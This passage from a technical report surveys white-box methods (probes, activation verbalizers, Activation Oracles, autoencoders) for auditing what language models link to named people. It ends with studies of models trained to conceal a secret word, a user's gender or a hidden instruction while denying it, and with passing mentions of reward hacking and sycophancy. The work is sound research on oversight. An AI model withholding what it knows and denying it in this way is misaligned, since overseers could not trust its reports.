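The extra training also made the model worse at answering questions about other entities, but their KEEN scores barely changed. For 85 of these entities, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva suspected that the information was still in the activations, so they copied the entity's activations from a middle layer to the second-to-last one, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. The later layers had apparently prevented the model from using this information in its answers.

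KEEN measures how much a model has learned about an entity, but doesn't identify which facts. If Maria Silva's score is 0.55, the auditor can't tell whether the model has learned her favourite food or her home town. One variant that uses 50 vocabulary tokens as inputs gives a rough idea of the subject. For example, "Senator" scored highly for the American politician Rand Paul. But KEEN learns from correct answers, so a false association between Holmen and murder wouldn't raise his score. It also tends to score entities too highly when the model has learned little about them, which would include most private people. Auditors can best use KEEN to choose which names need a longer search.

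### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025), Ni, Bi and colleagues trained correctness probes on 1,000 questions that a model had answered correctly and 1,000 that it hadn't. On questions people had typed into Google, the probes for Llama 3 8B were right 73.8% of the time when they used activations from before the answer, and up to 75.4% when they used activations from the answer itself.

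These figures are less impressive given that Llama 3 answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so a rule that always predicts that the model is wrong would be right 72.5% of the time. Training on balanced data may have lowered the probes' scores on this measure. They did better relative to the baseline on multiple-choice exam questions, scoring 72% to 74%, compared with 62.5% for always predicting that the model is right.

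A probe can also do well by recognising difficult questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes more mistakes in history than in other subjects. A probe that detects history questions would predict that the model doesn't know about Abraham Lincoln, even if it does.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for privileged information by training probes on another model's activations. For example, it compared how well a probe on Llama's activations and a probe on Gemma's could predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. On factual questions, the probe on the other model's activations did as well for two of the three main models, partly because the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. On factual questions where one model was right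 and the other wrong, the probe on the target model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The factual result is good evidence of privileged information, but the amount is small.

Even a probe that reads the target model may not be detecting truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated false answers that depend on the entity's name from those that don't. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is of the first kind, since the name and the city often appear together. To classify each answer, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

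They then tested how well existing detectors separated true answers from false ones, using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random true answer above a random false one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). On a Llama model, AUC was 0.86 to 0.93 for false answers that didn't depend on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for those that did. If a model had learned a strong link between Holmen and murder, such a detector might well rate the accusation as true. This is a serious flaw in a lie detector and a reason not to treat its output as evidence of belief, but it matters less in an audit of associations, which covers false links too.

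### Measuring hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* tests whether a model's internals contain more factual knowledge than its outputs reveal. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected a set *C* of correct answers and a set *W* of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number, and *K* is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

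$$K=\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\left[S(c)>S(w)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Random scores give a *K* of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals produces a higher average *K* than any score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relations with many possible answers: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to every question and had another model grade them. For 64% of questions, the sample lacked the true answer from Wikidata, so they added it.

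The first external score was the probability of the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. The third was the probability that the model said yes when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear correctness probe, which read the activations after the model had processed the question and answer.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each with one right and one wrong answer. The probe therefore had to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. If the training set had mixed known and unknown facts, the probe could have learned to detect whether the model knows the subject instead.

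The probe had a higher average *K* than every external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, it beat the best external score by a relative 40%, as 0.70 beats 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, and it was the main reason for Llama's small gap.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. A stricter count, which also required that no sampled answer was correct and that the true answer had a probability below 1%, gave 7.2%.

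### The Volvo B58

One of the questions put to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores for six answers, and the first two are correct.

| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
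| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so *K* is 3/8. When Gemma checks the answers, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a win. "Volvo" beats two wrong answers, so *K* is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so *K* is 1.

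Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so an auditor relying on samples would have missed it. But the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, so an auditor who reported only answers scoring above 0.5 would have reported nothing.

### How much of the gap is real

The training and test questions covered different facts, so the probe can't have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from its training labels. It could still have learned what a correct answer tends to look like. All the right answers in training matched Wikidata's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes answers more random. The true answers added to the test also came from Wikidata. If the probe gives higher scores to well-formed names, that could account for part of the 9%.

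Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, chose fairer wrong answers by taking up to eight correct answers to other questions about the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces. They compared the first tokens of these answers with that of the right answer. They tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, read the activations in three ways, and trained a control probe on random labels. For a substantial share of the questions the models got wrong, all three methods still ranked the right token first, so the wording of the answers can't fully explain this result.

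Ruscio and Thompson also tried to make the models give the right answer. At the last layer, they raised the activation's component in the direction of the right token to a level typical of successful answers. In most models, this made the right token the top prediction for most failures, but most of the complete answers were still wrong. Reading the start of an answer from the activations is limited evidence that a model knows the rest, since "Volvo" is the start of both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo Cars".

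Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that output probabilities already contain most of what researchers call hidden knowledge. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" alone gave 0.887. The score for "YES" was always higher, but usually by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the output scores' AUC.

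A general bias towards "yes" doesn't by itself explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. Villuri and colleagues also used different tasks, testing logic and movements on a grid rather than facts about entities. Their results still show that a model's one-word answer is too weak a baseline for judging a probe. A behavioural audit should score each candidate by the probability that the model accepts it.

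Better prompts may close more of the gap. *Inside-Out* asked for only the answer, so the model could not reason first. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B on the same four relations and a second set of factual questions. With 100 attempts per question, the models found more correct answers when they could reason first, including some they would almost never have found otherwise.

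Much of the benefit of reasoning came from recalling related facts, but some came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on the questions about the four relations rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Reasoning also has a drawback for an audit, because the model's final answer was more likely to be false if it had invented a fact while reasoning.

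Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models need only the right context to produce some apparently hidden knowledge. They gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had them complete it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could reproduce 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. When these models answered several ordinary questions about each fact without reasoning, they failed on 25% to 33% of the facts. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. An auditor may not be able to run the completion test for a private person, because the text from which the model learned about her may be unknown.

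These behavioural tests cover much larger models than the probing studies. The largest model probed in those studies was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which Ashuach and colleagues added as a check, and its results followed the same overall pattern. The 40% gap comes only from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap may be smaller in today's leading models, but behavioural tests alone can't establish that.

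Another weakness is that researchers rarely check what the model saw in training, as *LUMOS* (2026) points out. When a probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first, Gemma may have learned the answer in training or inferred it from the word "Volvo" in the question.

### Why ranking is not listing

The probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers supplied to it. Most came from the model's own samples, and the true answers that the model never sampled came from Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues found that the three models were right 21.2% of the time on average when they gave an ordinary single answer, and 23.7% when the probe chose from the 1,000 samples. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised this to 32.0%, so most of the improvement depended on someone already knowing the answer.

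An auditor without the answers has to supply a large set of candidates. Suppose the auditor tests 50 relations for Maria Silva with 100 possible values each, or 5,000 candidates, and the model holds 20 of them. The probe detects 90% of the attributes the model holds and wrongly accepts 2% of the others:

- Correct entries: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- False entries: 0.02 × 4,980 ≈ 100
- Precision: 18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

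Completeness is 90%, but about six in seven entries on the list are false. To reach 80% precision with the same 18 correct entries, the probe could produce at most four false ones, which requires a false alarm rate below one in 1,000. Testing all 243 WikiMem properties with 100 values each would produce nearly 500 false entries and reduce precision to below 4%.

A high *K* doesn't prevent this. If an attribute the model holds outranks 98% of the wrong candidates, about 100 of the 4,980 still rank above it. *K* also compares answers within one question, but an auditor has to decide which questions have an answer. Reporting only the top value for each relation would limit the list to 50 entries. But if the 20 attributes belong to 20 different relations, the other 30 entries are false, so precision can't exceed 40%.

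For some relations, the auditor can't list every candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues note that a question about someone's spouse has roughly 8.2 billion possible answers. Maria Silva could supply her husband's name, and the auditor could then use the probe to compare it with other names. As with WikiMem, a probe would score "murder" for Holmen only if the auditor had thought to include it as a candidate.

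A second test can remove many false entries. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 16 correct entries and two false ones would pass both tests, for a precision of 89%. Two probes trained on the same activations are unlikely to make independent mistakes, since both may favour common foods or Brazilian cities. A behavioural score that corrects for similar names, like the one in WikiMem, would be a better second test.

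## Models trained to describe another model's activations

A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and writes text about them. The auditor can ask it for Maria Silva's favourite food or put a broader question, such as "What do you know about this person?", and some verbalizers describe an activation without any question. A verbalizer can name a food that nobody suggested, whereas a probe can rank "pizza" above "sushi" only after someone has suggested both. Verbalizers come closest of all the white-box tools to producing an open-ended list of associations. But a verbalizer has also learned associations of its own, and it may report those instead of the target model's.

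### Inserting activations into an untrained model

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use an ordinary language model as the verbalizer, often a copy of the target. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the auditor runs the target model on a text and saves the activation at the last token of the name. The auditor then runs the verbalizer on an unfinished sentence, such as "The favourite food of X is", and replaces the activation at "X" with the saved one. If the saved activation carries the name's link to pizza in a form the verbalizer can use, the verbalizer should complete the sentence with "pizza".

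A copy of the target model can read the target's activation because both models represent information in the same way. If the verbalizer (the model that describes the activation) comes from another model family, the auditor first has to train a map between the two models' activations. Even with a copy, the output depends on the layer where the auditor inserts the activation. Researchers usually try every layer and count the result as correct if any output contains the right answer. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to choose among dozens of competing outputs.

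### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

Later in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations, and trained a verbalizer to do it. Each conversation in their data includes an instruction for how the assistant should behave, for example like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from part of a conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

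Karvonen and colleagues wanted a verbalizer that could answer questions very different from those in its training data. They trained their Activation Oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. About 64,000 came from the LatentQA data. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict the words just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so examples can be made from any text.

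To audit Maria Silva, the auditor runs the target on "My name is Maria Silva" and saves the activation at each token. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer they came from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation **v**ᵢ to the oracle's own activation **h**ᵢ at the matching placeholder:

$$\mathbf{h}_i'=\mathbf{h}_i+\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}$$

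The double bars stand for a vector's length. If the placeholder's activation has length 10 and the saved one has length 200, the formula shrinks the saved one to length 10 before adding it. This puts activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length, on the same scale.

Training the oracle took 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. An oracle trained on one model also works on fine-tuned copies of that model without further training, but the tasks it does well depend on the questions it was trained on. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared two oracles that differed in their training data. The second data set raised the AUC for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, from 0.808 to 0.950, but lowered the mean over five tests from 0.849 to 0.817. In an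 audit of associations, the oracle must report facts that are not in the text, and none of the three tasks above trains it to do that directly.

### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder does away with the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together, both built from copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

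$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *R* is the reconstructor. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that led to close reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Nobody has to know what an activation means, so the training needs no questions with known answers.

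An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers trained both models on example summaries before starting reinforcement learning. To produce the summaries, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. After this initial training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always predicting the average activation. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

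The two models could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the points in each one. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer descriptions generated without a question. First, an auditor may not know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Second, a question contains a hint. An oracle asked "Is this user Russian?" can guess a plausible answer from the question, while a verbalizer that mentions Russian had no such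 cue.

Both reasons apply to an audit like Holmen's. Computation is less of an obstacle here than in most audits, because each description takes about 500 tokens and a name has only a few activations to describe. But the training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activation. At "Silva" in "My name is Maria Silva", the most useful details may be the type of text, the last word and what is likely to come next. A faint link to Scrabble would contribute little to the reconstruction, so training would do little to make the verbalizer include it.

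### A baseline that never sees the activations

Li and colleagues checked whether verbalizers need the activations. They used a standard test with six relations, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company behind a product. In the main experiment, the target and the verbalizer started as the same model. The baseline was that model without the extra training. It received the original text and the question, but no activations, and answered from its existing training (zero-shot prompting). The scores below are the share of correct answers, averaged over the six relations.

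| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA training | Activations for every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Zero-shot baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline is the same model as the target, so it is also a simple behavioural audit. On this test, reading the activations revealed no more than asking the target would have.

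The tie may arise because the verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge. If the question is about the currency of the United States, the verbalizer only has to detect from the activations that the text mentioned the United States, and it can then supply "dollar" itself. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes a verbalizer appear to read the target's knowledge when it is reading only the target's input.

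To test whether activations contain enough information to reconstruct the input text and answer questions from it, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3, which answered the questions without seeing any activations. Llama 3 averaged 0.64 across the six relations, the same as the verbalizer. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that the verbalizer does more than reconstruct the text and answer from it, though the result doesn't prove that it works this way.

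A verbalizer from a different model family would make it easier to tell the two models' knowledge apart, but Li and colleagues got poor results when they trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations. Ministral scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six relations, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for Llama 3 reading its own activations.

### Reporting what the verbalizer knows

Li and colleagues then built PersonaQA, a set of invented people, each with the same six kinds of attribute as Maria Silva in this report's running example. In the first of its three versions, attributes fit the name, so someone with an Egyptian-sounding name might come from Egypt. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third uses made-up names and made-up values. For each version, the researchers trained a target model on biographies and interviews, then applied verbalizers that had not been trained on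 those texts. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama 3.

| Version | Zero-shot | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and values | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that the verbalizers mostly guessed from the name. On the shuffled version, their answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Patchscopes' 12% came mainly from favourite sports and board games. These have few common values, and Patchscopes had many outputs, so it could match the right one by luck.

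The zeros in the last row are surprising because the target had learned most of these attributes. But the test is harder than a real audit, since most attributes of real people are words that appear in any language model's training data. The made-up words were not in the verbalizer's training data, so it would have had to spell out an unfamiliar country or food from an activation.

Training the verbalizer on the missing facts raised its accuracy but made its answers harder to trust. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on a larger set of 200 made-up people, with at most ten values per attribute, and used it to read a target also trained on them. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 24% accuracy and Patchscopes 35%. They then used a verbalizer trained on these people to read a target that had no training on them. A faithful tool should have found nothing, but the averages were 27% and 37%. Guessing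 among ten values would account for roughly 10%, and much of the rest presumably came from the verbalizer's own training.

This mistake could mislead an auditor who uses a recent verbalizer to check whether an older model links Holmen to murder. The verbalizer may have been trained on news reports about his complaint, which contain both his name and the murder accusation. Its output could then include an association that the older model never had.

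The auditor can test for this by giving the verbalizer the name as plain text, with no activations, and discarding any attribute it still produces. If the auditor has a copy of the target from before the relevant training, they can also subtract that copy's activation for the same name and describe only the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders can describe such differences well enough to recover a trained-in secret word from most of the models tested.

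There is also evidence that a model can be trained to describe its own activations better than other models can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations respond to. They scored each description by how well it predicted the strength of the response across a text, with 100 meaning a perfect correlation. On activations from ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 and Qwen3-8B scored 21. A Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 13, or 34 after the researchers trained a map between the two models' activations. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the describing model and the target representing information in the same way.

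A verbalizer copied from the fully trained target should read the target's activations best, and whatever it adds from its own knowledge will mostly be true of the target. But the auditor could have obtained that added knowledge by prompting. An autoencoder built from the finished target has the same problem. For testing, a verbalizer built from an earlier version of the model is safer, because anything it reports about later training must come from the activations or from guessing.

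### Activation Oracles on 100 invented people

Karvonen and colleagues ran that test on their own rebuilt version of the shuffled PersonaQA, because the original isn't public. Their version had 100 people, and they trained target models on 500 biographies and interviews about each. The attribute values were ordinary words, which makes this test easier than the one with made-up values. The oracle had been trained to read the model's activations as they were before this training, and its own training data didn't include the biographies. The target processed only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle then answered an open question about each attribute.

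For the three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. Shuffling removed the clues in the names, so the improvement is good evidence that the oracles read something the targets had learned. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why it did better, but Claude may have learned the facts differently, and its oracle's training differed in several ways.

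When asked the same kind of open question directly, the fine-tuned open models answered correctly over 80% of the time. Prompting found nearly five of the six attributes per person, while the oracle found fewer than one. If the target holds exactly the attributes it gives when asked, the oracle's completeness was at most 14/80, or about 18%. Its precision was at most 14%, because it answers every question even when it has detected nothing.

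The oracle could still be useful if it found attributes that prompting missed. If all of its correct answers were of this kind, combining the two methods would raise the share of attributes found from about 80% to about 94%, but the auditor would also collect hundreds of false answers across the 100 people. If the oracle mostly found attributes that prompting also found, the gain would be close to zero.

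Karvonen and colleagues warn that nobody knows how high an oracle could score on this test, because the activations at a name may not contain all the attributes. A probe would normally indicate which attributes are there, but many values belonged to only three to five people, too few to train one. Karvonen and colleagues instead cite the probe that Li and colleagues trained on the 200 made-up people, which was right only 25% of the time.

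That probe's 25% accuracy doesn't show that an oracle with 14% accuracy is close to the best possible result. The probe was trained on 160 people, or about 16 for each value if there were ten, and activations have thousands of dimensions. With so few examples, a probe can fail even if the activations contain the information.

The targets' accuracy also depended on the question format. When the researchers changed the open questions to yes/no questions, such as whether Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance. The 80% figure comes from questions that resembled the training data, so it somewhat overstates how well prompting works. The oracles for Llama and Qwen outperformed the targets on yes/no questions, which suggests that the activations contained information the targets failed to use in that format. But an auditor could have obtained much of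 it by asking an open question.

### Hallucinated answers

Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these hallucinations, along with answers too vague to check. They attributed part of the problem to the LatentQA data, because an oracle learns to guess when the activations don't contain the answer to a training question.

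The researchers created new questions from the target's own step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also took more of the other training text from the target's own output, gave the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injected the activations more strongly.

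AObench, a set of tests built to measure the effect, covers hallucination, vagueness, secret words, hidden numbers and other tasks. One test takes identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it reads more than the tokens. The overall score, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions produced the largest single increase. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. AObench's PersonaQA item covers the instructions given to the model rather than facts about named people, so these gains may not carry over to such facts.

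An easier remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that most samples agree on. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models trained to conceal a secret word. Without filtering, the oracle was right on 46.6% of items. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree left answers for only 19.4% of items, but 94.3% of those answers were right. The filter reduced the number of correct answers from about 47 to about 18 per 100 items.

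In an audit of associations, agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence than that precision suggests. If the verbalizer itself links the name Maria Silva to Brazil, it may output "Brazil" ten times out of ten regardless of what the activations contain. As with LMP2, the auditor needs invented names to detect such defaults.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of a question could shift scores by 10% in oracles they had trained. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often defaulted to "No". On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUC of 0.83.

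An oracle's failure to mention an association is even harder to interpret than a wrong answer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found, contrary to their expectations, that training an oracle on a model with a secret word can make it worse at reading that model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model identified the word 94% of the time, while one trained on the model with the secret identified it only 35% of the time. A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. An oracle trained on a heavily fine-tuned model could therefore miss the associations that fine-tuning added, so its failure to mention murder would be poor evidence that the model doesn't associate Holmen with murder.

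### Trusting the details of a description

Autoencoder descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions' claims about the input text, which are easy to verify. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but included a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

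An audit of a named person needs correct details because its purpose is to find them. Most other uses can tolerate a description that gets the theme right and the details wrong. "Enjoys a board game" is too vague to be much use, but specific claims like "enjoys Scrabble" are the kind most often false. A description that correctly identified an accusation of murder but invented the victim would contain a serious error.

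The researchers found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. True claims tend to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The effect of deletion is too noisy to judge individual claims. Recurrence across neighbouring tokens may be less useful for names, since a short name has few tokens and the activation at "Maria" can't reflect the "Silva" that follows. The auditor could instead look for claims that recur when the same name appears in several different texts.

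All of these checks concern the input text. If the text contains only Maria Silva's name and the description says she likes pizza, they can't test that claim. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective can't establish whether such a claim is true either. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "likes chess" for people whom the target links to Scrabble, the reconstructor could learn to turn "chess" back into the right activation.

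The available evidence supports the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified those activations better.

More training doesn't reliably help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked autoencoders for Qwen3-8B on several tests. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction and some scores kept improving, but other scores levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer may drop useful information to make room for details that help more with reconstruction.

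Adding a reward for statements that another model could verify against the text made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The reward was used only for a final 50 rounds because applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. It can't directly reward a true claim about what the target model has learned, because the text doesn't contain the evidence.

Bazzani and Mossing also found a case in which descriptions revealed more than prompting did. They had Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age group, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave Qwen either the text or descriptions of a few of its activations while it read the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. This is better evidence of privileged information than the standard tests provide, because the same model made the judgement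 in both conditions.

The behavioural side of this comparison could have been made stronger, for example by having Qwen write its own notes on the text before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. These traits come from the style and content of a long text, whereas an audit of Maria Silva starts from a name and looks for facts that the target learned elsewhere.

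An auditor can test a specific claim in a description by editing it and checking whether the target's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. With a strong enough change, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time. For Maria Silva, the auditor could change "pizza" to "sushi" in the description and then ask the target about her favourite food. If the answer changed, the auditor would know that the activation can influence it, but not that the activation originally contained pizza, because adding sushi could change the answer either way.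 The auditor would need to make the same edit for people whom the target doesn't link to pizza and compare the results.

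## Finding attributes and beliefs that a model withholds

Most of the comparisons so far used models that would answer a direct question, so prompting was hard to outperform. Suppose a developer trains a model on Maria Silva's biographies and then trains it to deny knowing anything about her. Asking the model for her favourite food fails, but it may still suggest a pizzeria when it plans her birthday dinner. To do so, it has to compute her link to pizza somewhere in its activations. White-box methods should have their biggest advantage over prompting in cases like this, and several groups have built models to test this.

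### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model that use a piece of information while denying that they have it. The secret-word model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word doesn't appear in its training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints. The gender model answers questions as if the user were a woman (another version assumes a man). For example, it recommends the daily iron intake for women but says it has no information about the user's gender. The hidden-instruction model receives an ordinary request together with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in the style of a telegram. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it.

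The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. On tasks that depended on the secret, each model did about as well as the original model did with the secret stated in its prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It received a prompt, a response and the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, which made its task easier than a real audit. For gender, a random guess is right half the time. For the hidden instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and another model scored the closest one from 0 to 100.

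The white-box tools helped a great deal when the prompts were ordinary requests. The auditor named the secret word 42% of the time from the hints alone, and 85% of the time when it also had a list of the tokens whose vectors most resembled the model's activations. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features raised its accuracy on gender from 52% to 85%. Neither tool helped when the researchers applied it to the original model, so the information must have come from the training that gave the model its secret.

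The table shows the results for prompts that demanded the secret outright.

| Secret | Response alone | Best white-box method | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Hidden instruction (score) | 13 | 52 | 97 |
| User's gender | 50% | 87% | 98% |

The best black-box method had the models continue partly written text instead of answering questions. Its success suggests that the models had learned to withhold the secret in their answers but not in other kinds of text.

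The white-box tools did badly on the secret word because a model can refuse a question without working out the answer, which leaves little to read in the activations. An auditor should therefore record activations while the model does a task that requires the attribute, such as planning Maria Silva's dinner, rather than while it declines to discuss her.

Activation Oracles did better than the earlier white-box tools on these models. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles scored 21% on the secret word, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and 59% on the hidden instruction, against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on the secret word and on gender, but the black-box method scored much higher on the hidden instruction.

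The oracles also needed only one question per task, while some earlier methods needed several steps. But Karvonen and colleagues chose between two wordings of each question by testing them on separate prompts, and Cywiński and colleagues tuned their methods similarly. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tune a method this way.

### Censored models as a natural test

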